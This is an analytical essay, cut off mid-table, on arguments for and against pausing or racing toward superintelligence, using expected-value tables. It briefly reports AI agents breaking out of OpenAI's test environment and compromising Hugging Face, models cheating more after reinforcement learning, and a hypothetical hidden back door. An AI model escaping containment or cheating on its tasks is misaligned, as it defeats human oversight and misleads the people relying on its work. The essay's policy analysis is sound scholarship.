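PauseAI, a campaign run largely by volunteers, wants governments to stop development of the most powerful general-purpose AI until people know how to make it provably safe. PauseAI's *FAQ* asks readers to imagine being invited on a test flight of a new aeroplane that its engineers think has a 14% chance of crashing. The 14% is AI researchers' mean estimate of the chance of very bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and their median estimate was 5%.

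Hardly anyone would board the plane, and a 5% chance of a fatal crash would deter people just as well. Someone who values her life at 1,000 times the pleasure of the flight should refuse to board if the chance is above 0.1%. But she loses almost nothing by staying on the ground, and the analogy works for AI only if waiting would also mean losing almost nothing. PauseAI doesn't say that a pause would have no downside, but its answer doesn't count any loss from the delay. The argument that precaution costs nothing if the danger is unreal is therefore a reconstruction.

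Other advocates argue from the probability of catastrophe alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told reporters that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable" (Fortune (2025)). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), say the same of a 10% chance, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But they acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some routes to authoritarian rule. They judge that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

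### Bostrom's operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) replaces the aeroplane analogy with heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but without it his disease will kill him. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. If so, a pause does the most harm when the danger is unreal, which is the case where it was supposed to do none, because most of the people who die during the pause could have lived.

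His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people alive today will live for another 40 years on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live for about 1,400. Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

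(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The choice between now and never leaves out "later", so Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in that year. Rearranging his solution gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting:

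(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5% in the model), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone has fallen to about 19%. If research removes half each year, the best time is when that chance has fallen to about 3.4%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* converts these thresholds into waiting times, some of which are below.

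| Risk removed each year | Starting from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The top right cell follows from the assumptions, although it looks mad. If waiting never makes the machine any safer, a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years, which is more than 40. The result is also sensitive to how people value future years. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, then under the model they should never launch when the risk is stuck at 50% or more. With the same discount, someone who starts from a 20% risk and removes 10% of it a year should wait 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, that person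 should launch at once.

Bostrom expects the most productive safety research to come just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he would develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully releasing it. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### What the operation leaves out

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He has 2.5% of people die every year from the start so that they live 40 more years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, only about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people, because most people are fairly young and will die much later. Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6% when research removes 10% of the risk each year. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they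 age, but someone who starts from a 20% risk should still wait several years rather than eight months.

The model also adds up years regardless of who gets them. Under the model, building a machine that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and give the others 1,400 years each would be an improvement, since that averages 56 years per person.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was dismayed by Bostrom's paper, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it counts only people who are alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work helped to found the view that future generations matter enormously. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves future people for later work. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Whether future people are counted affects the answer more than any other assumption, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation assumes,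 generously to Bostrom, that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. The table gives the number of percentage points by which a pause must reduce the risk of extinction to save more lives than it loses.

| Length of pause | Deaths during the pause | Reduction needed, counting only people alive now | Reduction needed, counting ten future people for each one alive |
|---|---|---|---|
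| 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 points | 0.07 points |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.7 points | 0.34 points |
| 20 years | 1.2 billion | 15 points | 1.4 points |

Scher and colleagues say that their halt might last for decades. If only living people count, a 10% risk of extinction can't justify a 20-year halt on these figures, because the halt could lower the risk by at most 10 points. To justify it, they would have to count future people or use a higher estimate of the risk. They do think the risk is higher than 10%, but their remark that 10% is already unacceptable depends on something besides the lives of living people.

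Häggström's other objection is about consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. That guess isn't based on a survey, but if it is right, expected years of life are a poor measure of what people want.

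Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom was answering, reply in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that "now or never" is a false dichotomy. They would think it a tragedy if humanity never built minds greater than its own. They concede that delay would lead to deaths if superintelligence were safe, but they expect superintelligence to kill "exactly the same people". This is a claim about p, and it doesn't reduce the harm a pause would do if the danger is unreal.

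Their suggestions for saving lives without superintelligence would reduce the harm of delaying it. They recommend gene therapy, cancer vaccines, AI built for narrow medical tasks, and preserving the brains of people who die, in case later medicine can revive them. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so that last option may be worth little. Johnnie Moore, who signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, also wants AI tools that help to cure diseases and calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Bostrom agrees that better medicine could strengthen the case for waiting. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years.

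### Catching up and clamping down

A pause can also fail to make anyone safer. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, including pausing too early, which leaves people unwilling to pause again when it would help. One of the most serious is a sudden catch-up. If companies stop training larger models but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first model after the pause may be far more powerful than the last one before it. For example, if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget buys eight times as much after six years. People would have had no practice with the models in between. In the formula, q would be higher than p, and a pause would be harmful even if it cost nothing.

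PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* answers that the pause should cover hardware improvements too, and should not end until people know how to build safe AI. It would also let governments approve some training runs so that researchers could keep learning from larger systems. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms as well. These are reasonable answers, but each makes the pause longer or wider and so raises C.

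Restrictions on AI development also need a strong authority to enforce them. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 top-end AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would help to find the rest. Bostrom worries that such a system could push the world towards totalitarianism, or that an exemption for national security would move AI into military hands. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development concentrates power too, and they expect less authoritarian risk under their agreement than without it. If they are right, this risk is a reason to support the agreement, but nobody has good figures for the risk with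 or without it.

The harm done by a pause depends heavily on its type. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. Such a pause may last only a few months. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)), which would allow much more time for research but also means many more lives could be lost to the delay.

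### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that combines two precautions with very different downsides. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development temporarily, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get.

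Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. It gives no date, so the pause's cost would depend on how quickly Congress and the regulator worked. The regulator would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. This is the sponsors' answer to the Trump administration's complaint, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that America can't pause because China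 won't.

The permanent ban corresponds to the option of never building superintelligence in Bostrom's simplest model. If superintelligence could eventually be made safe, people would lose all its benefits unless a future Congress repealed the ban. By contrast, Yudkowsky, Soares, and Scher and colleagues all want to build superintelligence later.

The bill's definition further increases what people would lose under the ban. It covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This is a weaker requirement than being far more capable than people at nearly everything, and a court might find that some existing models already meet it. People would then lose benefits they enjoy today, as well as possible future cures.

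### Chalk for a doomed climber

The examples so far were designed so that a precaution could at worst waste money or time. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that making AI safer could make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which will improve her grip and get her higher but won't save her. You shouldn't give it to her, because a fall from higher up may kill her, whereas a fall now will only break a few bones.

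One argument against AI safety measures has four premises. First, a serious safety failure, such as one that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it fails. Fourth, we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

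Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply. In one, optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing every disaster takes fine control, while causing one doesn't. They add that even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance would sometimes put danger ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both getting stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but the later he first falls behind, the worse it will be.

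A second reply is to limit the harm the failure does. They think this faces the same obstacles, and that it may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures both delay the failure and limit its harm. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab as she fell, so a fall from higher up might do less harm.

The remaining reply is to look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack worse, because that attack is now on the town, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but doubt that AI is like it, since preventing small disasters might attract investment and bring the large one sooner. They also regard it as a reckless gamble to hope that AI will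 do enough good before it fails to make up for the failure.

The argument depends most on the certainty of failure. Suppose that without safety measures AI will fail early and do 10 units of damage. With them, it will either never fail or fail later and do 1,000. The measures are then worthwhile only if they have more than a 99% chance of preventing failure altogether, so the argument can still hold if there is some doubt about its first premise, as its proponents claim. But if the later failure would do only twice as much damage as the early one, the threshold falls to 50%. The fallibility of people and devices is a reason to put the chance below 100%, but it doesn't show whether the chance is nearer to 99% or 50%, or how fast the damage grows.

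The table also leaves out the option of getting the climber down, which here means pausing AI development. A pause is a safety measure that doesn't let AI become more powerful in the meantime, unless it leads to the sudden catch-up described above. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, so it may support a pause better than it supports doing nothing. A small failure can also lead to a pause. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced development after the models that broke out of its test environment compromised the company Hugging Face. That fits the idea that an early failure does less harm than a late one, but nobody had to withhold safety measures for this failure to happen.

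### If an AI may be conscious

A similar argument concerns harm to AI systems themselves. If an AI may be conscious, and so able to have experiences such as pain, we should treat it as if it were, because if it isn't, we will only have been kind to a machine.

In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue only that people owe some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they suggest one in a thousand as the threshold. That is much less than treating the being as if it were certainly conscious, so the full argument is a reconstruction. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues warn against both harming AI systems that matter morally and caring for systems that don't.

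Wrongly denying that an AI matters could be terrible, because a company can run millions of copies of it. But wrongly granting that it matters can do harm too. People might spend money on machines that could have helped humans or animals, or give up ways of keeping AI under control. Long, Sebo and Toni Sims (2025), in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between the two. Developers confine their models, watch them, deceive them in tests and alter them by retraining, all of which would raise serious moral questions if done to people. A company that stopped doing these things out of concern for its models might endanger everyone else. Precautions to protect AI can therefore conflict with precautions to protect people from it.

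The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that precautions should be proportionate to the risk. His *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) explains why it is hard to judge that risk for AI. Chatbots learn from human writing and can play a human character convincingly, so millions of people may believe they are conscious when they aren't. A real but very alien form of consciousness might also go unnoticed. If we protected every AI that seemed conscious, we might protect the wrong ones.

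The rule for precautions helps here because it applies to each measure separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is conscious. Letting it end abusive conversations might have a downside of 1 and a benefit to the model of 1,000 if it can suffer. The threshold is then 0.1%, so the measure is worthwhile. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in 2025, partly as a precaution of this kind with little downside. Giving the model a legal right never to be switched off or retrained might have a downside of 5,000 and a benefit of 10,000. The threshold is then 50%, so a 1% chance is far too low. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that there are options between treating an AI as a person and treating it as an appliance.

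The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks small measures won't always be enough. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (2023), he considers a system that may deserve the same rights as a human being or far less. If we grant it full rights, we may sacrifice real human interests for nothing, for example by rescuing it from a fire instead of a person. If we refuse, we may be guilty of something like slavery or murder. He prefers an option this dilemma leaves out: avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. He and Mara Garza call this the design policy of the excluded middle.

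| | The system deserves full rights | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Build it and grant them | It gets its due | People make sacrifices for nothing |
| Build it and refuse them | A grave wrong | People have a useful tool |
| Do not build it | Nobody is wronged | People do without the tool |

Not building the system avoids the worst result in each of the other rows, but it doesn't dominate them, because in the right-hand column people lose the tool. How much they lose depends on how many systems a policy of not building would rule out. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), Schwitzgebel expects that companies will soon build systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others, and that nobody will know which theories are right. If he is correct, the policy could rule out many of the most useful systems that companies want to build.

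## Arguments that ignore how a choice changes the odds: racing and fatalism

A dominance argument can list every state, put the right result in every cell and still recommend the wrong act if it lacks independence, meaning that the act changes how likely the states are. Whether China rushes to build superintelligence may depend a great deal on what the United States does, and whether alignment succeeds may depend on how hard people work at it. Whether an AI deserves rights, by contrast, doesn't depend on what people decide to do about it.

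Jeffrey's example is a nation deciding whether to give up its nuclear weapons. Suppose its people would rather be conquered than fight a nuclear war, and in peacetime would rather spend the money on something else:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post about Jeffrey's book, quotes a premise Jeffrey thought the argument needed, that the probabilities of war and peace "are the same, no matter which act is performed". Anyone who believes in deterrence will reject that premise. If the chance of war is 10% with the weapons and 80% without them, keeping them has an expected value of −10, compared with −30 for disarming.

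With these values, disarming is still the better choice unless it raises the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who thinks it would raise the chance only from 10% to 20% should disarm, since disarming is then worth 30. Jeffrey also noted that an advocate of disarmament could accept that weapons deter deliberate wars but reply that they cause accidental ones. If the two effects cancel out, the premise is true.

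### Smoking and air raids

The philosopher Nate Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, describes giving up smoking in 2013. He enjoyed it, but he didn't want to get cancer. He then considers an argument that he should have carried on. If he gets cancer, he would rather have had the pleasure of smoking, and the same is true if he doesn't. He will either get cancer or not, so it is better to smoke.

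The practical mistake is obvious, because smoking causes cancer. Charlow asks which step of the logic goes wrong. Both conditional statements seem true when you look at one column at a time, and so does their combination, "if I get cancer or I don't, it's better to smoke". Its "if" part is bound to be true. Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", then gives the conclusion that it is better to smoke.

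He answers that a statement can be acceptable in a weak sense, because it fits the table we're using, without being reasonable to accept. Modus ponens preserves only reasonable acceptability. Here the table is faulty because it treats cancer as unaffected by smoking. So a person can agree with both halves of a dilemma and reject its conclusion without being illogical.

Dummett (1964) recalls in *Bringing About the Past* that many Londoners used an argument of the same kind against going to air-raid shelters during the Second World War. They reasoned that either a bomb was going to kill you or it wasn't. If it was, your precautions wouldn't work, and if it wasn't, you didn't need them, so precautions were pointless. People even applied this to particular bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or didn't.

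The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thought each half of this argument was reasonable but not valid. If you suppose that you will be killed, it may be reasonable to infer that precautions would fail, but it doesn't follow logically, since you might be killed because you stayed in bed. An argument by cases proves its conclusion only if the conclusion follows in each case, and here it follows in neither. As Charlow points out, someone who survives in a shelter would usually think the shelter might have saved her.

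Suppose an air raid would kill 10 people out of 1,000 if they all stayed in bed, but only 2 of those 10 if they all went to the shelter. Two people will die and 990 will live whatever they do. The fatalist ignores the other eight, who will die only if they stay in bed. Since nobody knows who they are, each person has a 1 in 125 chance of being one of them, so going to the shelter is worthwhile for anyone who would put up with more than 125 uncomfortable nights to save her life.

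Dummett considered a harder case, in which a father hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and prays that his son was one of them. Someone tells him that his son has either drowned or not, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett observed that this is the fatalist's argument with the tenses changed, so anyone who rejects one version needs a reason to accept the other. The father might believe that God knew beforehand that he would pray and could have acted on it. Most people would say that a prayer can't affect a shipwreck that is already over, but that is a claim about causes, and "either he has drowned or he hasn't" doesn't support it.

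### The argument for racing

*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, giving the most common reason for not slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead in AI, he said, "then nothing else matters". Vice President JD Vance had raised the same worry in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him about a pause.

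Bessent and Vance discuss only the case in which China races, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions both cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first outcome follows if nobody else builds it, and the second if somebody else does. Together, these remarks make a dominance argument that we are better off building superintelligence whether or not our rivals do. This is a reconstruction, and Amodei would not accept it as a case for racing, since he goes on to call building too fast reckless and wants companies to slow down.

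In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call the belief behind the argument the "dominance doctrine", meaning military dominance. People who hold it expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. The leader could then easily disable every other country's defences. They think racing gives the United States and its allies the best chance of winning, though they don't promise a win.

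With invented numbers, the argument looks like this:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −5 | 10 |
| Hold back | −10 | 6 |

Building is better by 5 if the rival races and by 4 if it holds back. But a rival that sees us building may be more likely to build. Suppose that it races with a probability of 0.9 if we build and 0.3 if we don't. Then

EV(build) = 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 10 = −3.5

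EV(hold back) = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 6 = 1.2.

Holding back is better overall, even though it is worse in each column. If building makes a race 90% likely, holding back is the right choice as long as it lowers that probability below about 59%.

Bessent in effect says that holding back wouldn't reduce the chance of a Chinese race at all. He would presumably also enter a much larger loss in the bottom left cell. If that cell were −1,000, holding back would be right only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese race to less than 1%. That would be a powerful argument for building, but it would depend on disputable estimates of the stakes and of how Chinese leaders would react.

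### When building does dominate

If the rival has already decided, or can't find out what we decide, its choice is independent of ours and building dominates. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the rival races whatever we do, building is worth −3.5 and holding back is worth −8.4. The race argument therefore holds in this case, provided the numbers in the cells are right.

If the rival faces the same table, building dominates for it too. Both countries then build, and each ends up with −5 when it could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if both kept quiet than if both confessed. Neither prisoner has reasoned badly, and they would do better only by finding a way to act together.

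For countries, the way to act together is an agreement that each can verify. Its value is easier to see if the columns describe how the rival would respond to us, so that our choice no longer changes their probabilities:

| | Rival races whatever we do | Rival holds back whatever we do | Rival does what we do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −5 | 10 | −5 |
| Hold back | −10 | 6 | 6 |
| Hold back only while we can verify that the rival does | −5 | 6 | 6 |

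The earlier probabilities correspond to 30%, 10% and 60% for these three columns. Building is still worth −3.5 and holding back 1.2, but the agreement in the bottom row is worth 2.7. The agreement weakly dominates simply holding back, because it gives the same results with a friendly rival and a better one with a hostile rival. It is also better than building, unless a rival who would hold back anyway is more than 2.75 times as likely as one who would copy us.

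The bottom row assumes that we would notice a rival racing in time to catch up, and that the third kind of rival exists. Verification can help with the second assumption, because a country that wants to hold back but fears being cheated can then do so.

### The case that agreements fail

But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would like to be the first kind while looking like the third. Suppose both countries sign the agreement. A country that cheats gets 10 if nobody catches it, and −5 if the other side finds out and starts building again. If v is the chance of catching a cheat, cheating has an expected value of 10 − 15v, compared with 6 for keeping the agreement. Keeping the agreement is better if v is above 4/15, or about 27%, which even mediocre inspectors might achieve.

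But if superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, the prize for successful cheating is far more than 10. If it is 100, inspectors have to catch about 90% of cheats. Threatening to retaliate later, the usual way to keep rivals honest, doesn't work against a rival whose first successful cheat wins for good. Cheating may also be hard to detect. Large data centres are conspicuous, but a better algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads and on their laptops.

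OpenAI's leaders made a version of this case in 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expected the cost of building superintelligence to fall every year and the number of groups trying to build it to grow. They wrote that stopping all of these groups would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. The agreement Scher and colleagues have since proposed does include a great deal of surveillance, and they don't claim it would catch everything.

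In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply that the belief that motivates racing also implies that racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence is powerful enough to give one country control of the world, a rival that sees itself losing has a reason to attack first. A system that powerful is also dangerous if its makers lose control of it, and it could destroy democracy in the country that wins. Amadori and colleagues similarly worry that someone in the winning country, such as an engineer who hides a back door in the system, might use it to seize power from the elected government.

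These risks change the numbers in the cells. Suppose that a country that builds alone has a 20% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, an outcome worth −30, and that the left-hand column already allows for this danger. The 10 in the top right cell of the first race table becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, which is 2. That is less than the 6 for holding back, so building no longer dominates, even if the rival's choice is independent. Each country now does best by doing what the other does, and should hold back if it thinks the other's chance of racing is below 4/9, or about 44%.

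Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that trusts the other has no reason to cheat. But the countries' leaders have to believe in the danger of losing control. With these numbers, building stops dominating when the chance of losing control is above 10%. If losing control were worth −1,000, the threshold would be about 0.4%. Supporters of the dominance doctrine mostly expect the builders to stay in control, so the two sides disagree about whether AI can be controlled at least as much as they disagree about China.

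### Cutting corners to stay ahead

A race may also make each builder less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI is then safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. When e = 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

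If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the level of enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. If skill matters a great deal, a team can't gain much by reducing safety, so the race is safer.

If everybody's skill is public, the result depends on the gap between the best team and the second best. At full enmity, the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead, because the runner-up would drop every precaution to win. The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1). The chances of disaster, with μ and e both equal to 1, are as follows:

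| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everybody knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The effect of information surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks than one that is guessing. The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that the winner takes everything and that safety always slows a team down. But they show why the −5 for racing against a rival shouldn't be treated as fixed, since it depends on how many others are racing and how much they hate to lose.

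### "It is coming anyway"

Companies have their own version of the race argument. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI later that year. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, hoping to show that a careful company could succeed. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

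Even if superintelligence is coming anyway, a new company can affect when it arrives and how safe it is. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20% if a careful company stays out. If it enters, it has a 50% chance of taking the lead, and its caution would then reduce the chance of disaster to 10%. If the other companies carry on as before, its entry reduces the overall chance to 15%. But if the competition makes them hurry, and the chance of disaster when one of them leads rises to 40%, the overall chance rises to 25%. Entering is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster when another company leads stays below 30%.

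Some evidence suggests that new competitors make others hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than three months later. But when Anthropic held back a model, that didn't stop the others. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it at the time, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that autumn.

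Anthropic did not hold back for long. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about one of the company's later models, Amodei had given the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", though this was never a hard public commitment. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race. That month, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving. Curi and colleagues quote him as saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

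The race to the top has had some success too. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause and gave its competitors' behaviour as a reason.

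Nobody can rerun the past ten years without OpenAI or Anthropic to find out whether they made the race safer. The evidence shows that companies react to one another, which refutes the claim that a careful company's entry makes no difference to what the others do, but it doesn't settle whether the others' risk in the example should be nearer to 20% or 40%. Karpf thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations change companies' incentives. If he is right, a company that says "it is coming anyway" has also left out the option of campaigning for rules that would slow every company down, including itself.

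### The limits proposed in late 2026

Some companies now ask for such rules. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. In 2023, Altman and Brockman had stressed that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, but they now wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future.

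Their argument for shared limits is the prisoner's dilemma from the point of view of a company that wants to be careful. In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment, and Constantin quotes the company's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If every company had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind by stopping.

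They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the main measure. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. A lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores. He accepted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

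Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power. A better algorithm can make a model more capable without using more chips. A limit on chips wouldn't account for this improvement, but perplexity would reflect it because the model's predictions would get better. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

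Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Companies could also game it, and a limit on loss would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning instead. That could be a bad trade, because the openly available models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared cheated more often after more of this training.

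Publishing the scores is also a small test of the race model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know how close the race is, so companies that share their scores without ever agreeing on a limit might make things worse. But companies can't enforce a limit without those scores. Kaplan's reply is at least a sign that one company's choice can influence another's, since OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's within weeks.

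So far this falls far short of the verifiable agreement in the table. According to Constantin, OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. An understanding between two American companies would also do little to reassure Bessent, who is worried about China.

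### If alignment is either easy or hopeless

The air-raid argument has a counterpart in AI safety. If alignment is easy, companies will manage it without special effort. If it is extremely hard, no effort will be enough. So work on alignment is either unnecessary or useless. This reconstructs an attitude more than any published argument, but each half of it is common.

A person who reasons this way, like the Londoner who stays in bed, forgets the cases in which effort decides the result. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods would be largely sufficient, and the main dangers would be misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, disaster was a real possibility, but extensive scientific and engineering work could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody could make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build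 it.

Suppose that work on alignment costs 1, that safe superintelligence is worth 1,000, and that in the intermediate scenario the work raises the chance of getting it from 20% to 60%. Compared with doing nothing, the work then has these results:

| | Easy | Intermediate | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
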